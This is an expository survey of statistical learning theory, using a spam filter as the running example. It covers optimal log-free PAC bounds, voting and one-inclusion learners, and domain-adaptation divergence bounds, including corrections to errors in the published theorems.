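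Removing the logarithm rarely gives a smaller bound in practice, because the constant becomes large. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) keeps the constants in a standard chaining proof, and its result translates into a bound of 60√(d/m) on the expected gap. For d = 10 and m = 10,000 this is 1.9, while the constant-1 bound of the previous section is 0.095. The chaining bound falls below one half only when m exceeds 14,400·d. It is smaller than the constant-1 bound only when ln(2em/d) exceeds 3,600, which requires m/d to have more than 1,500 digits. A more careful proof would lower that threshold, but it is unclear by how much.

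Alon and colleagues also extended the log-free rate to real-valued functions, such as a filter that outputs a probability of spam. The VC dimension is replaced by the *fat-shattering dimension* at scale γ, written d, which is the size of the largest set of e-mails on which the functions can go above or below chosen thresholds in every combination, with a gap of at least γ between the high and low values. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² gives an error of at most γ + ε. Earlier results achieved either this sample size or this error, but not both. The γ term cannot be removed, because functions that vary by slightly less than γ can fit every sample point separately without adding to the dimension.

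### The logarithm at small error rates

Like the classical root term, the chained bound is too large for filters with few errors. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, state the sharper version, which follows from work by Li and colleagues in 2001. For a classifier with empirical error r, the gap is at most a constant times

√( r·(d ln(e/r) + ln(1/δ))/m ) + (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

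The logarithm in the first term is 1.7 at r = 1/2, so it hardly matters there, but it grows to 5.6 at r = 0.01. At r = 0 the first term disappears, leaving d ln(m/d)/m, the same order as the 1989 realizable bound.

In 1989 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved that no learner can guarantee a realizable error below the order of (d + log(1/δ))/m. The d term comes from rare e-mails. Suppose a class shatters ten e-mails, one of which makes up nearly all the mail while the other nine each arrive with probability 1/m. A sample of m e-mails misses any given rare one with probability about 37%, and the learner then has to guess its label and is wrong half the time. With m = 10,000, the expected error is at least about 0.017%. The log(1/δ) term comes from a single e-mail of probability ln(1/δ)/m, which the sample misses with probability about δ.

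Unlike this lower bound, the 1989 upper bound for consistent classifiers (those that make no mistakes on the sample) contains a logarithm. An example adapted from *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) shows why it cannot be removed from the upper bound. Suppose users receive only 2,000 different messages, all equally likely and all legitimate, and H contains every filter that blocks at most ten of them, so d = 10. A sample of 10,000 e-mails misses 13.5 of the messages on average, and at least ten with a probability of about 86%. A filter that blocks ten missing messages is consistent, but its true error is 10/2,000, or 0.5%, which is five times d/m. With ten million e-mails and a suitably larger stock of messages, the same construction gives about eleven times d/m. The ratio grows like ln(m/d) as m increases.

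In this example a filter that blocks nothing is also consistent, so ERM could avoid the extra error by choosing well. It no longer can if there are 2,010 messages, H contains only the filters that block exactly ten, and the ten spam messages are chosen at random and never arrive in practice. The learner sees only legitimate mail, and about 23 or 24 messages are missing from its sample. Any filter in H must block ten messages, and on average between five and six of them will be legitimate. The true error is then about 0.28%, however the learner chooses. A learner that may return a rule from outside H can block nothing and make no mistakes. Learning theorists call a learner *proper* if it always returns a member of H and *improper* otherwise.

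Kontorovich and Larsen found the same logarithmic factor for ordinary linear classifiers. In two or more dimensions, a consistent linear classifier with a free cut-off can have an error of order d ln(m/d)/m. This can't happen in the plane when the boundary must pass through the origin, because any wrong boundary is then the true one rotated in one of two directions, and a larger rotation mislabels everything that a smaller one in the same direction does. The union bound therefore needs only two terms, which gives an error of at most ln(2/δ)/m for every consistent classifier. For 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05 this is 0.037%, against 0.70% from the 1989 bound with d = 2. The VC dimension alone therefore doesn't determine whether the bound for a class needs the logarithm.

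### Predicting from a graph of labellings

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found an improper learner without the logarithm, the *one-inclusion graph* algorithm, which they published in full in 1994. It lists every labelling that H can give to the m labelled e-mails and the new one. Each labelling is a point in a graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one e-mail. The algorithm puts an arrow on every edge. The labels of the m known e-mails leave at most two possible labellings. If two remain, an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts the new e-mail's label from the labelling at the head of the arrow.

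To bound the error, suppose that each of the m + 1 e-mails in turn is the new one. The prediction is wrong exactly when the arrow on the corresponding edge points away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes is the number of arrows that leave that labelling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any collection of labellings from a class of VC dimension d has at most d times as many edges as labellings. Hall's theorem then implies that the arrows can be chosen so that at most d leave any labelling. Since each e-mail is equally likely to be the new one, the expected error is at most d/(m + 1), or 0.1% in the running example. For thresholds on a spam score, the graph is a single path and all the arrows can point the same way, so at most one leaves each labelling.

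The guarantee is for the average over samples. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022), Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy constructed versions of the algorithm that meet this guarantee but have large error on an unlucky sample. For these versions, no bound much better than Markov's inequality holds. Markov's inequality bounds the error by d/(δm) with probability at least 1 − δ, which in the example is 2% at δ = 0.05 and vacuous at δ = 0.000001.

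The same four researchers repaired this in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023). They train one-inclusion rules on the first t examples for every t in the last three quarters of the sample, and combine the predictions. Leaving out the early rules is essential. A rule trained on t examples has an expected error of about d/t, and these errors add up to about d ln m from t = 1 to m, but only about 1.4d from t = m/4 to m. The combined predictor has a true error of at most 9.64·(d + ln(2/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

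### Voting

Several algorithms since 2015 run ERM on different parts of the sample and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The first, by Hans Simon, was almost optimal. In 2016 Steve Hanneke modified it to reach an error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, and his was the first method to do so with high probability. It works recursively and, for 10,000 examples, trains about 1,500 classifiers on overlapping subsets. In 2023 Kasper Green Larsen proved that *bagging*, a common method that trains each classifier on a random resample of the data, is also optimal. Bagging needs on the order of log(m/δ) classifiers.

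The simplest majority vote splits the sample into thirds and combines three classifiers, each trained to be consistent with one third. In 2024 Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy proved that this method's expected error is optimal. Their high-probability bound had an extra factor of order log log(min(m/d, 1/δ)), which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

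Voting helps because the majority is wrong on an e-mail only if at least two classifiers are wrong on it. In the example with 2,000 messages, suppose each of the three filters wrongly blocks ten messages chosen at random from those not in its own third of the training data. Each filter then has a true error of 0.5%. Any two filters share only 0.05 wrongly blocked messages on average, and there are three pairs, so the vote has an expected error of at most about 0.0075%.

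The proof has to cover every rule for choosing a consistent classifier, including rules that tend to produce the same mistakes each time. Let k = m/3 be the number of e-mails in each third, and let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random third mislabels e-mail x. The average of p over the mail is the expected error of one classifier, and the average of p² is the expected share of mail that two independent classifiers both mislabel.

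Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound how much mail can have a large p. Let G be the set of e-mails with p above a, and β its probability. A third of the sample contains about βk e-mails from G, and the classifier gets them all right. Yet on average it mislabels more than a share a of G. The 1989 theorem, applied inside G, makes this unlikely when βk is large, and the result is

β ≤ (160/(a·k))·( d ln(e/a) + 1 ).

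The average of p² is the integral of 2a·β over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, and the integral of ln(e/a) is 2, so the average is at most 320(2d + 1)/k, with no logarithm. For a single classifier the integral is of β alone, so the 1/a remains and integrating it brings back the logarithm.

To get a result that holds with high probability, the proof bounds the chance that two classifiers both mislabel all of q test e-mails. It adds the e-mails one at a time, conditioning on the mistakes so far, and each step multiplies the bound by at most 960/k. The q-th moment of the overlap is then at most (62,400(d + q)/k)^q. Setting q to ln(1/δ), rounded up, and applying Markov's inequality gives a true error of at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ. Rawal first found a longer proof. GPT-5.5 Pro, prompted with a few hints from that proof, proposed the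 step-by-step recursion that the published version uses.

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, reach the optimal expected error with a different method. They pool the training sample with a ghost sample and measure how much one can infer from a classifier's pattern of mistakes on the pool about which e-mails it was trained on. This information can be of order d log m for ERM. They prove that it is of order d for a randomised vote of five classifiers, each trained on a separate fifth of the training sample, and that the vote's training error is of order d/m. Five classifiers are enough because at most one of them can have trained on any given e-mail in the pool or on its ghost partner, so if the vote is wrong, at least two of the other four must be wrong.

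### The agnostic case

Let L* be the smallest true error of any classifier in H. If L* is not close to zero, chaining already shows that ERM is optimal, with an excess error over L* of order √(d/m). If L* is zero, the voting methods are optimal. Mathiasen and colleagues closed the range between these cases in August 2026. Their learner has, up to a constant factor, an excess error of at most

√( L*·(d + log(1/δ))/m ) + (d + log(1/δ))/m,

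and no learner can improve on this order for any value of L*. The bounds for ERM have an additional factor √(log(1/L*)) on the d part of the first term, and log(m/d) on the d part of the second. The extra factor on the first term is 1.2 at L* = 25%, 1.9 at 3% and 2.6 at 0.1%, so ERM loses little unless the class contains a nearly perfect classifier.

Kontorovich and Larsen report that an earlier algorithm by Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) was optimal when L* was at least d ln⁹(m/d)/m, and that Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025) covered values up to d/m. They call the range in between small, which is true in the limit. At m/d = 1,000, however, ln⁹(m/d) is about 36 million, so the unresolved range contained every error rate above d/m. The 2024 result covers any error rates below one half only when m is more than about 6·10¹³ times d.

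The new learner extends the one-inclusion graph to all 2ᵐ⁺¹ labellings of the m + 1 e-mails, because in the agnostic case the true labelling may be one that no classifier in H produces. If the true labelling differs from the nearest one in H on ρ e-mails, at most ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,202d arrows leave it. The coefficient of 1 on ρ is important because the coefficient of 15 in an older construction by Philip Long would allow an error of 15L*. To choose the arrows, Mathiasen and colleagues consider random halves of the data without the hidden e-mail, fit the best classifier in H to each half, and record how often it gets the hidden e-mail right. Chaining then bounds how well H can fit random signs, which is the only step of the proof that uses the VC dimension. The learner averages the predictions of such rules over the middle third of the sample and uses the last third to turn the average into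 a yes-or-no classifier.

Two papers from November 2026 change the assumptions. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) obtains the sample size (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for classes whose members may be undefined on some inputs. Uniform convergence can fail for such classes, so the usual proof for ERM does not apply. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study the case where every input has one correct label but no classifier in H matches all of them. The sample size then depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its classifiers disagree. If K is infinite, the sample size still grows like 1/ε², as in the general agnostic case. If K is finite, a learner that combines ERM with memorised labels needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples,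 ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on d and δ. For some classes this is the best possible.

### What the log-free bounds are worth in numbers

The next table gives the realizable bounds for d = 10, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Bound on the true error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Any consistent classifier (1989) | (2/m)·(d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)) | 2.6% |
| Combined one-inclusion rules (2023) | 9.64·(d + ln(2/δ))/m | 1.3% |
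| Majority of three (2026) | 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/m | vacuous |

The majority-of-three bound drops below one half only after about 260 million e-mails. With that many, the 1989 bound for a single consistent classifier is about two in a million. Ignoring the δ terms, which favour the older bound even more, the majority-of-three bound is smaller only if 2·log₂(2em/d) exceeds 10⁷. That requires log₂(m/d) to be at least about five million, which makes m/d a number with roughly 1.5 million digits or more.

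The constant in the agnostic theorem is 7·10⁸, or 2·10⁸ if log(48/δ) replaces log(1/δ). With the smaller constant and L* = 3%, the bound falls below one half at around 9·10¹⁶ e-mails. This bound would be smaller than the relative-deviation bound of the previous section only if the natural logarithm of m/d exceeded roughly 10¹⁶.

These constants come from the proofs, and the methods may do much better than they suggest. In the majority-of-three proof, accounting for three pairs of classifiers and three blocks multiplies 62,400 by nine to give 561,600. Markov's inequality multiplies this by e, and simplifying the formula multiplies it by at least another six. None of these factors is a measurement of how a vote of three behaves, and in the example with 2,000 messages the vote had a far smaller error than its members.

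Not every log-free proof has a huge constant. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the 2023 bound is smaller than the 1989 one at every sample size where either is below one half. However, its algorithm takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new one-inclusion graph for each e-mail it classifies, and in the running example each graph can have up to about 10³⁴ labellings.

### Extra data that are correct but not independent

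All the optimal learners rely on the examples being independent. In January 2026, Larsen and colleagues tested this dependence with a *monotone adversary*, an imaginary opponent who sees the sample and can add any e-mails to it, as long as their labels are correct. The learner receives the combined data in random order and must then classify fresh e-mails from the original distribution. Because the added labels are correct, the extra data might seem harmless.

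The added e-mails have little effect on ERM in the realizable case. A classifier that fits the combined data also fits the original m e-mails, so the 1989 bound still holds with the original m, however many e-mails the adversary adds. Learners that vote, however, can lose their advantage. In the example with 2,000 legitimate messages, suppose each possible set of ten messages also has a marker, a legitimate message that users never receive. The adversary finds ten messages that are missing from the sample and adds six copies of that set's marker. Suppose also that the ERM rule blocks a set of ten whenever it sees the set's marker. With over 99% probability, at least two of the three thirds contain a marker, so the vote blocks all ten messages and has the same 0.5% error as a bad consistent filter.

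Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that this ERM rule is artificial, so they prove the same result for a rule that picks a consistent classifier at random from a class containing one good filter and a thousand near-copies of each bad one. For any vote whose members each train on at least t examples, about 2m/t added e-mails can raise the error to order d log(m/d)/m. Bagging and Hanneke's algorithm use large subsets, so a constant number of added e-mails is enough for them too.

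The one-inclusion graph can do much worse than ERM. Larsen and colleagues take 2m equally likely messages, each with a twin that never arrives, and classifiers that each block one message and its twin. Again all mail is legitimate. The adversary adds the twin of every message in the sample. When a message outside the sample arrives, the graph has a single edge, between the labelling that blocks it and the labelling that blocks nothing. The algorithm's rule allows either direction for this edge, so a random choice is wrong half the time. At least half of the messages are outside the sample, so the expected error is at least 1/4 even though the VC dimension is 1. If the adversary has to choose the extra e-mails before seeing the sample, the algorithm keeps its d/(m + 1) guarantee.

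Larsen and colleagues prove that voting can lose its logarithmic improvement over ERM, returning to ERM's worst-case rate. They do not prove that voting is worse than ERM by more than a constant, or that bagging behaves this way on ordinary data. They could not find a learner that achieves d/m against this adversary, nor prove that none exists. In all their counterexamples, a majority vote of the whole hypothesis class makes no mistakes.

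ERM's robustness also requires all the labels to agree with one classifier in H, and only e-mails from the distribution on which the filter will be used count towards the sample size in the bound. If 100 of 10,000 training e-mails come from that distribution, the bound is the same as for a sample of 100, which is vacuous at d = 10.

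## Adding a divergence term for a second distribution, 2004 to 2010

The VC theorem does not cover training e-mails from a different distribution, however similar the two mailboxes are. From 2004, Shai Ben-David and several co-authors extended the bound to such e-mails by adding a penalty for the distance between the two distributions. The penalty must be computable from unlabelled e-mails, because the new user has labelled few or none.

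### Total variation distance

The obvious measure of the gap between two distributions P and P′ is the *total variation distance*, d₁ = 2·sup |P(B) − P′(B)|, where the supremum (least upper bound) is over all measurable sets B. It lies between 0 and 2. If both sets of users agree on what is spam, the emails a filter misclassifies form one such set B, so the target error exceeds the source error by at most d₁/2.

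We can't estimate d₁ from samples without knowing more about the distributions. Suppose there are a trillion possible messages. In one case, both mailboxes draw evenly from all of them, so d₁ = 0. In the other, the messages are split at random into two halves and each mailbox draws evenly from a different half, so d₁ = 2. If we sample 10,000 e-mails from each mailbox, we will almost certainly see 20,000 different messages in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in.

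*Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) cites a result of Batu and colleagues that, for n possible outcomes, there are pairs of distributions at a distance of at least 1/3 that no method can reliably tell apart with fewer than about n^(2/3) samples. Estimating the distance takes more data. According to *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017), the best estimator needs more than about n/ln n samples, and comparing the observed frequencies directly needs more than about n.

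No sample size is large enough to estimate d₁ reliably for arbitrary continuous distributions. Jiao and colleagues quote the classical negative result in terms of the lowest error rate any rule can achieve when telling two equally likely distributions apart, which is 1/2 − d₁/4. For every sample size and every estimator of this rate, some pair of distributions makes the estimate wrong by almost 1/4 on average. Always guessing 1/4 does just as well in the worst case, because the rate lies between 0 and 1/2.

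Total variation also counts differences that no filter in H can detect. Kifer and colleagues describe two distributions that differ only on real numbers whose ninth decimal digit is 5, yet their distance is 0.2. For a more extreme case, suppose spam scores have three decimals and differ only in the last digit, which is odd in all source mail and even in all target mail. Then d₁ is 2, its maximum, but a filter that flags scores above a threshold treats the two mailboxes almost identically.

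### The A-distance

Kifer and colleagues wanted to detect when a stream of data changes its distribution, for instance the measured strength of metal beams leaving a factory. Their method compares a reference window of early data with a window of the latest data. It needs a distance that finite samples can reveal, and they obtained one by restricting the sets B to a collection 𝒜 that the user cares about:

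d_𝒜(P, P′) = 2·sup |P(A) − P′(A)| over the sets A in 𝒜.

This is the *A-distance*. When the data are real numbers and 𝒜 is the set of half-lines below each cut-off, it is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two samples. The A-distance is never larger than d₁, and it is 0.004 in the example with odd and even digits.

A collection of sets has a growth function and a VC dimension just as a class of filters does, since a filter corresponds to the set of e-mails that it flags. Applying the VC argument to samples S₁ and S₂ of m′ points each, Kifer and colleagues obtain

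P( for some A, |P₁(A) − P₂(A)| and |S₁(A) − S₂(A)| differ by at least ε ) < 4·G(2m′)·exp(−m′ε²/4),

where S₁(A) is the fraction of the first sample that falls in A. The exponent is what the VC theorem with a = 1 gives when each of the two samples takes up half of ε. Kifer and colleagues then state the same bound for d_𝒜 itself, which is a slip. The A-distance contains a factor of 2, so the exponent should be −m′ε²/16. With G(2m′) at most (2m′)ᵈ, the corrected bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the A-distance exceeds its sample value by at most

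4·√( (d ln(2m′) + ln(4/δ)) / m′ ).

The transfer papers use this formula but cite other theorems for it. Those theorems concern a second statistic from the 2004 paper, the *relativised discrepancy*, which divides the difference in probability by the square root of the average probability. This makes it more sensitive to changes in rare events, for the same reason that the relative-deviation bound is tighter for filters with few errors.

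### Training a classifier to tell source from target

Ben-David and colleagues brought the A-distance into learning theory in their 2006 paper. They take 𝒜 to be the sets that the filters in H flag, which gives the *H-divergence*:

d_H = 2·sup |P_S(h flags the e-mail) − P_T(h flags the e-mail)| over the filters h in H,

where S is the source and T the target. To estimate it from m′ unlabelled e-mails of each kind, we label every source e-mail "source" and every target e-mail "target", then look for the classifier in H that separates them best. Let err be the fraction of the 2m′ e-mails that this classifier puts on the wrong side. If H contains the opposite of each of its members, then

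empirical H-divergence = 2·(1 − 2·err).

To prove this, suppose a classifier assigns a share s of the source sample and a share t of the target sample to the source. It misclassifies 1 − s of the source sample and t of the target sample, so err = (1 − s + t)/2 and s − t = 1 − 2·err. A classifier that does no better than guessing gives a divergence of 0, one with 5% errors gives 1.8, and a perfect one gives 2.

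Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues train a linear classifier with a convex loss and use its error instead. They acknowledge that this can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it, because the trained classifier can't make fewer mistakes than the best one. This is a drawback because an upper bound on the target error needs an estimate that is never too low.

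### The 2006 theorem and its correction

A small divergence doesn't help if no filter in H suits both mailboxes. The *joint error* λ measures this. It is the smallest value of source error plus target error that any single filter in H achieves, and we write h* for the filter that achieves it. The 2006 theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over m labelled source e-mails, every h in H satisfies

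target error ≤ empirical source error + √( (4/m)·( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ) + d_H + λ.

The square-root term is the VC bound with Vapnik's 1979 constant. A second theorem in the paper replaces d_H with its estimate and adds the estimation term given above. This theorem has a misprint that puts the factor 4/m in front of the square root instead of inside it. In the running example (d = 10, m = 10,000, δ = 0.05), that would make the term 0.0038 instead of 0.190.

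The proof also contains a more serious mistake. It requires a limit on how much two filters' rate of disagreement can differ between source and target, but the H-divergence doesn't provide one because it compares how often a single filter flags mail. Suppose existing users receive messages A and B in equal shares, and the new user receives C and D in equal shares. One filter flags A and C, and the other flags A and D. Each flags half the mail in both mailboxes, so d_H is 0. If the second filter is always right, then λ is also 0, and the first filter has a source error of 0. With unlimited data, the 2006 theorem therefore bounds the first filter's target error at 0, but its actual target error is 1.

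In 2007 Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected this in a footnote to the appendix of the paper's long version. The authors include all those of the 2006 paper except Ben-David. They let HΔH stand for the set of all disagreements between two members of H, so that each element flags the e-mails on which some pair h and h′ give different labels. The *HΔH-divergence* is the A-distance for these sets:

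d_HΔH = 2·sup |P_S(h and h′ disagree) − P_T(h and h′ disagree)| over pairs h, h′ in H.

In the example, the two filters never disagree on the source distribution and always disagree on the target distribution. The HΔH-divergence is therefore 2, and half of it is 1, which equals the first filter's target error.

### The 2010 theorem, line by line

Ben-David and colleagues published the standard version in the journal paper of 2010. Let the filters come from a class of VC dimension d, and take m′ unlabelled e-mails from each distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

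target error ≤ source error + ½·(empirical HΔH-divergence) + 4·√( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

In the proof, R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the source and target errors of h, and R_S(h, h′) and R_T(h, h′) are the probabilities that h and h′ disagree on an e-mail drawn from the source and target distributions, respectively.

1. R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + R_T(h, h*). If h mislabels an e-mail, then either h* mislabels it too or the two filters disagree on it. This is the triangle inequality for classification error.
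2. R_T(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h, h*) + |R_T(h, h*) − R_S(h, h*)|, which holds for any two numbers.
3. |R_T(h, h*) − R_S(h, h*)| ≤ ½·d_HΔH, by the definition of the divergence.
4. R_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*). If two filters disagree on an e-mail, at least one of them mislabels it.
5. Adding these up gives R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·d_HΔH + R_S(h*) + R_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ.
6. The estimation term covers the difference between the true divergence and the one measured on the unlabelled samples.

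Source labels enter the bound through R_S(h) and λ, while target labels enter only through λ. Steps 1 to 5 involve no sampling, so they also hold for a filter trained elsewhere.

One of the spam filter's new users has subscribed to a newsletter that others report as spam. This user receives the same mail as the others, so the divergence is 0. The newsletter is 5% of the mail, and every filter mislabels it either for this user or for the others, so λ is at least 0.05. If H contains a filter that labels all other mail correctly, the bound is the source error plus 5 points, which is the true target error.

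The bound is much looser under covariate shift. In the earlier example, newsletters rose from 5% to 60% of the mail, and the error of a filter that misclassified 20% of them rose from 2% to 12.4%. If two filters in H can disagree on all the newsletters and on nothing else, half the divergence is 0.55. The bound is then 57% plus λ, which is vacuous even without sampling error. The looseness comes from step 3, which replaces the disagreement between h and h* with that of the worst pair in the class. If h* is nearly perfect, h and h* disagree on at most about a fifth of the newsletters, but nobody can know that without labels from the new user.

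### The VC dimension of HΔH

The 2d in the estimation term comes from the claim that the VC dimension of HΔH is at most twice that of H. Ben-David and colleagues support this by noting that a two-layer network with two hidden threshold units can represent any member of HΔH, but that representation holds only if H consists of linear classifiers. They cite Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 textbook, where the relevant chapter is *The VC-Dimension of Linear Threshold Networks*. The textbook's general bound for such networks is 2W·log₂(2k/ln 2), where W is the number of adjustable weights and k the number of units. Here k = 3 and W = 2d + 3, which gives about 12.5d + 19, not 2d.

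The claim that HΔH has VC dimension at most 2d is false for classes in general. Suppose five e-mails are arranged in a circle, and H contains the 16 filters that flag nothing or a run of one, two or three neighbours. H shatters any two neighbouring e-mails. It shatters no three, because a run of four would be needed to flag the outer two of three neighbours without the middle one, or to flag all of three that are not consecutive. The VC dimension d of H is therefore 2. But every subset of the five is the set on which two of these filters disagree. For example, a filter that flags a run of three and one that flags the other two disagree on all five. HΔH therefore shatters five points, one more than 2d. This example doesn't settle whether the claim holds for the class of all linear classifiers, which the experiments use.

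Similar guesses have been wrong before. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) recounts that researchers long thought the VC dimension of intersections of k half-spaces in n dimensions was of order nk, until Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii showed that it is of order nk log k.

For every class H of VC dimension d, the VC dimension of HΔH is below 10d. Two labellings from H determine each labelling from HΔH, so HΔH can label n points in at most G(n)² ways, which is at most (en/d)²ᵈ by the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Shattering n points requires 2ⁿ labellings, so n ln 2 must be at most 2d·(1 + ln(n/d)), which fails once n exceeds about 9.4d.

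*Better Diameter Algorithms for Bounded VC-dimension Graphs and Geometric Intersection Graphs* (2023) describes the counting argument as folklore. It uses nᵈ in place of (en/d)ᵈ and so derives a weaker limit, of order d log d. *A Sauer-Shelah-Perles Lemma for Sumsets* (2018) proves that if HΔH has VC dimension D, then H has at most on the order of n^⌈D/2⌉ labellings of n points. This gives a lower limit on D, which must be at least 2d − 1 if the growth function of H reaches order nᵈ.

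The 2010 theorem doesn't depend on the faulty step. Its proof needs only a bound on the number of labellings that HΔH gives to 2m′ points. That number is at most G(2m′)², which is at most about (2m′)²ᵈ, and the logarithm of (2m′)²ᵈ is 2d ln(2m′), the expression in the theorem.

The factor 4 in front of the root is too large, however. It is the right factor for the whole divergence, but the theorem uses half the divergence, so half the estimation error is enough. With this change and the sharper form of the lemma, the term becomes

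2·√( (2d ln(2em′/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m′ ).

### How much data the bound needs

The table gives both versions of the estimation term for δ = 0.05.

| d | m′ | As printed in 2010 | With factor 2 and the sharper lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 1,601 | 5,000 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

The last row uses the dimensions of the paper's own experiment on product reviews. Neither an error rate nor half a divergence can exceed 1, so the unlabelled data in that row contribute nothing to the guarantee. We would need about 98 million unlabelled e-mails from each distribution for the printed term to fall to 0.1 at d = 1,601, or about 14 million with the sharper version.

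The 2010 theorem contains the true source error, so estimating that error from labelled data adds another term. With the square-root term of the 2006 theorem, a gap of 0.1 between true and empirical source error requires about 6.4 million labelled source e-mails at d = 1,601 and δ = 0.05. The constant-1 bound would reduce this to about 1.35 million. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) restates the theorem with both estimation terms in one formula and the older constant 8 in the source term. For d = 10 and 10,000 e-mails in each sample, the two terms add up to 0.84, so even a filter with no mistakes on the source sample, an empirical divergence of 0 and λ = 0 would only be guaranteed a target error of at most 84%.

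Chaining would remove the logarithms from both terms. This relies on the dimension of HΔH being of order d, since order d log d would put a logarithm of d back into the divergence term. At 6.4 million e-mails the factor ln(2em/d) is about 10, so a log-free bound with a constant near 1 would need a much smaller sample. With the constant that Mathiasen and colleagues obtained from a standard proof, however, an expected gap of 0.1 at d = 1,601 requires about 576 million examples. Better rates also affect only the two sampling terms. The divergence and λ depend only on the two distributions and the class, so collecting more data does not change them.

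### Tagging biomedical text

Ben-David and colleagues stated the 2006 theorem for inputs that a fixed function, the representation, has turned into lists of features. They concluded that a good representation should make both the training error and the divergence small.

They tested this on part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The source was financial news from the *Wall Street Journal*, with 100 labelled sentences, or about 2,500 words. The target was abstracts of biomedical papers, without labels for training. Half a million unlabelled words from each side served to estimate the divergence. They compared three representations:

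- The original features, about three million yes-or-no properties of a word and its context.
- A random projection, which compresses these features into 200 random combinations.
- Structural correspondence learning, a method by Blitzer and colleagues. It picks "pivot" features that are common in both kinds of text, describes the other features by how often they occur together with the pivots, and compresses the result to 200 dimensions. Words that play the same grammatical role in the two fields should then look alike.

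| Representation | Training loss | Estimated A-distance | Tagging error on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

An A-distance of 1.796 means that the discriminator confused financial and biomedical words only 5% of the time. With the other two representations, it confused them more than 44% of the time, which is close to guessing. Structural correspondence learning had a low loss and the smallest distance, and it also had the lowest error, as the theorem suggests.

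The other two rows don't fit as well. The sum of loss and distance is 1.80 for the original features and 0.48 for the random projection, so the bound without λ is lower for the random projection, which made more than twice as many errors. (According to the paper's text, the random projection had the lower error, but its table shows the opposite.) A likely reason is that the experiment left out λ. The random projection destroys much of the information about grammar, so perhaps no linear classifier on the projected features does well on either kind of text. The loss is also only a stand-in for the error rate, and the theorem covers two labels while tagging has many.

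The bound would have been vacuous. Linear classifiers on 200 features have d = 201, so with 2,500 labelled words the source term of the 2006 theorem is 1.17, which exceeds the maximum possible error of 1. The paper nevertheless proposed learning a representation that directly minimises the sum of training error and divergence. This can lower both of those measurable terms while λ grows.

### Mixing source and target data

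Often the new user has labelled a few e-mails. Blitzer and colleagues, and then the 2010 paper, asked how much weight these should have next to a large source sample. Let m_T and m_S be the numbers of labelled target and source e-mails. The learner picks the filter that minimises

α·(empirical target error) + (1 − α)·(empirical source error),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 ignores the target data, α = 1 ignores the source data, and α = m_T/(m_T + m_S) gives every e-mail the same weight.

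The choice of α trades off two errors. By the argument in steps 1 to 5, the weighted error of a filter differs from its target error by at most (1 − α)·A, where A = ½·d_HΔH + λ, so weight on the source introduces a bias. Weight on the target introduces noise, because there are few target e-mails and each of them counts for more. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for weighted examples shows that the noise grows with √(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S), which is smallest when every e-mail has the same weight. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess over the best possible target error is at most twice

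√d·√( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) + (1 − α)·A.

Suppose we start from target data alone and move a small weight w to the source. The first term falls by about w·√(d/m_T), and the second rises by w·A. The bound therefore falls only if √(d/m_T) is larger than A, that is, if m_T is below d/A². Above that threshold, the bound is lowest with target data alone, even with unlimited source data.

With d = 1,601 and a measured distance of 0.715 between DVD and clothing reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 target examples. Below that threshold, the best α depends on both sample sizes. It is 0.53 for 1,000 target and 2,500 source examples, which gives each target example about 2.8 times the weight of a source example.

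Ben-David and colleagues also describe a second threshold, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using, but their formula for the best α doesn't contain one. When m_T is under d/A², the best α is below 1 however small the source sample, and it falls gradually from 1 towards 0 as the source sample grows.

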